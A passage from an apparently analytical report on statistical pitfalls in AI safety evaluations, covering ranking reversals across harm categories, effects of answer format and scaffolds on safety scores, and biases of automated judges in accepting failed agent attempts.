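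| Command R | 47.6% | 9.1% | 52.3% | 91.3% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average of the 20 models and Command R had the worst. The first check for a possible reversal is whether the ranges of their category rates overlap. They do, since Command R's unsafe rate in its best category (9.1%) is lower than Haiku's in its worst (54.5%), so this check can't rule out a reversal. The same is true of every other pair, because every model had an unsafe rate of 9.1% or lower in one category and at least 54.5% in another.

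The same summary figures rule out a full reversal between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whatever mixes of categories an evaluator uses. If one model is at least as safe as another in every category, its average and its best, median and worst category rates must all be at least as good as the other's. Sonnet has a lower average than Gemini, so Gemini can't be at least as safe in every category. Sonnet's worst category is worse than Gemini's, so Sonnet can't be at least as safe in every category either.

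Haiku and Sonnet also fail this check. Haiku's worst category score is better than Sonnet's, but Sonnet's median is slightly better. Their averages differ by 0.2 points, so a small change in the category weights could reverse their order. The averages mask these differences and reflect only one mix of categories, so the two models' positions at the top of the list are not evidence that Haiku is safer in general.

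Haiku's figures are better than Command R's on all four measures, so it may be safer in every category. Even then, Command R could look safer overall if the two models were tested on very different mixes of prompts. Haiku had its worst rate on privacy and impersonation, and Command R had its best on misinformation. For Command R to lead overall, privacy prompts would have to make up more than about 48% of Haiku's set, and misinformation prompts the same share of Command R's, if the other nine categories in each set were equal in size. In an even mix, each category would make up 10%.

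Each category rate is also uncertain. Haiku gave 12 unsafe answers to 22 privacy prompts, which gives a standard error of about 11 points.

Contreras found no significant difference between any two of the 20 models, partly because of the choice of test. The test treated each model's ten category scores as separate observations, so the large differences between easy and hard categories counted as random error. Comparing individual answers would show a significant difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, Haiku and Command R. Their 34-point gap across 226 prompts is about eight standard errors, even without the extra precision from pairing answers to the same prompt.

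### Answer format as a slice

Evaluators often break results down by topic but not by answer format. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a model that scored 83% safe on a test of social bias when it chose from a list of options, and 99% when it answered the same questions without the options. Across five models and five tests, changing the format shifted scores by 5 to 20 percentage points.

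The 16-point difference on the bias test is about as large as the difference between small and large kidney stones in the surgery study. It could have a similar effect if two methods faced different shares of multiple-choice and open questions. If the share of open questions were 12.5 points higher for one method, and the format affected both methods equally, the method with more open questions would gain a two-point advantage from the format alone. Labelling questions only by harm category would not reveal this.

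The format can also change without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tested six models inside scaffolds, programs that organize a model's work on a task. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the results. It lowered the safety score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 queries. But it also removed the answer options when it split up the questions. A version that kept the options recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. Removing options therefore helped on the bias test but lowered measured safety on the combined set of tests.

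A researcher who wants to know whether the scaffold weakened the model's safety training should hold the question format constant, but a developer who plans to release the scaffold unchanged wants the overall result, because removing the answer options is one of the scaffold's effects. But multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to a product whose users write requests in ordinary language.

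Gringras also found that models' rankings differed greatly across the study's four safety tests. The estimated reliability of ranking models by a combined score was zero, on a scale where one is perfect. But with only four tests, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.752, so a combined score could be anywhere from useless to fairly reliable.

### Judges with opposing patterns

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of AI judges, comes closer to the conditions for a full reversal. It re-analysed 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four AI agents, each labelled by experts as a success or a failure. Li examined how often 15 automated judges accepted a failed attempt as a success (false acceptance). These mistakes concern the agents' ability, but a judge of safety could make similar ones.

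On the same tasks, judges accepted the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, 5.0 percentage points more often than those of other agents, and the failures of Llama 3.3, the least successful, 6.7 points less often. But judges were more likely to accept a failure if another agent had solved the task. The 14 language-model judges accepted an average of 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent solved and between 23% and 26% on the rest. Weaker agents fail more of the tasks that others solve, which raises the overall rate at which judges accept their failures.

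An invented example shows how these patterns could produce a full reversal. A strong agent and a weak agent attempt the same 500 tasks, and a judge reviews their failures.

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no agent solved | 12 accepted of 80 failures (15%) | 8 accepted of 80 failures (10%) |
| Tasks that another agent solved | 6 accepted of 20 failures (30%) | 80 accepted of 320 failures (25%) |
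| All failures | 18 accepted of 100 (18%) | 88 accepted of 400 (22%) |

The judge wrongly accepts a larger share of the strong agent's failures on both kinds of task, but a larger share of the weak agent's failures overall. This can happen because the false acceptance rate covers only failed attempts, and the agents failed different sets of tasks even though they attempted the same ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether the judge favours one agent should compare their failures on the same tasks.

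Li's data contain opposing patterns but not a full reversal, and the evidence for those patterns is limited. Four agents are too few to establish that judges are generally more lenient towards stronger agents. The difference between task types roughly halved after Li adjusted for agent and task source, and it remained statistically clear for only four of the 15 judges.

Li then tested both patterns on programming tasks, with 35 agents, 250 software problems and three judges. The first pattern held, with an average correlation of 0.82 between an agent's success rate and the judges' leniency towards it on the same problems. The second pattern reversed. Judges accepted a failed solution between 38 and 48 percentage points less often when all the other agents had solved the problem than when none had. Weaker agents fail more of the widely solved problems, so both patterns lowered these agents'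 false acceptance rates. On these tasks, the overall rates would tend to exaggerate the judges' leniency towards stronger agents instead of hiding it.

An evaluator can't assume that a bias found on one kind of task will have the same direction on another. Correcting a judge's errors with data from an older agent can also make a comparison less accurate. When Li used the judges' error rates on one version of a programming agent to correct the score of the next, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.
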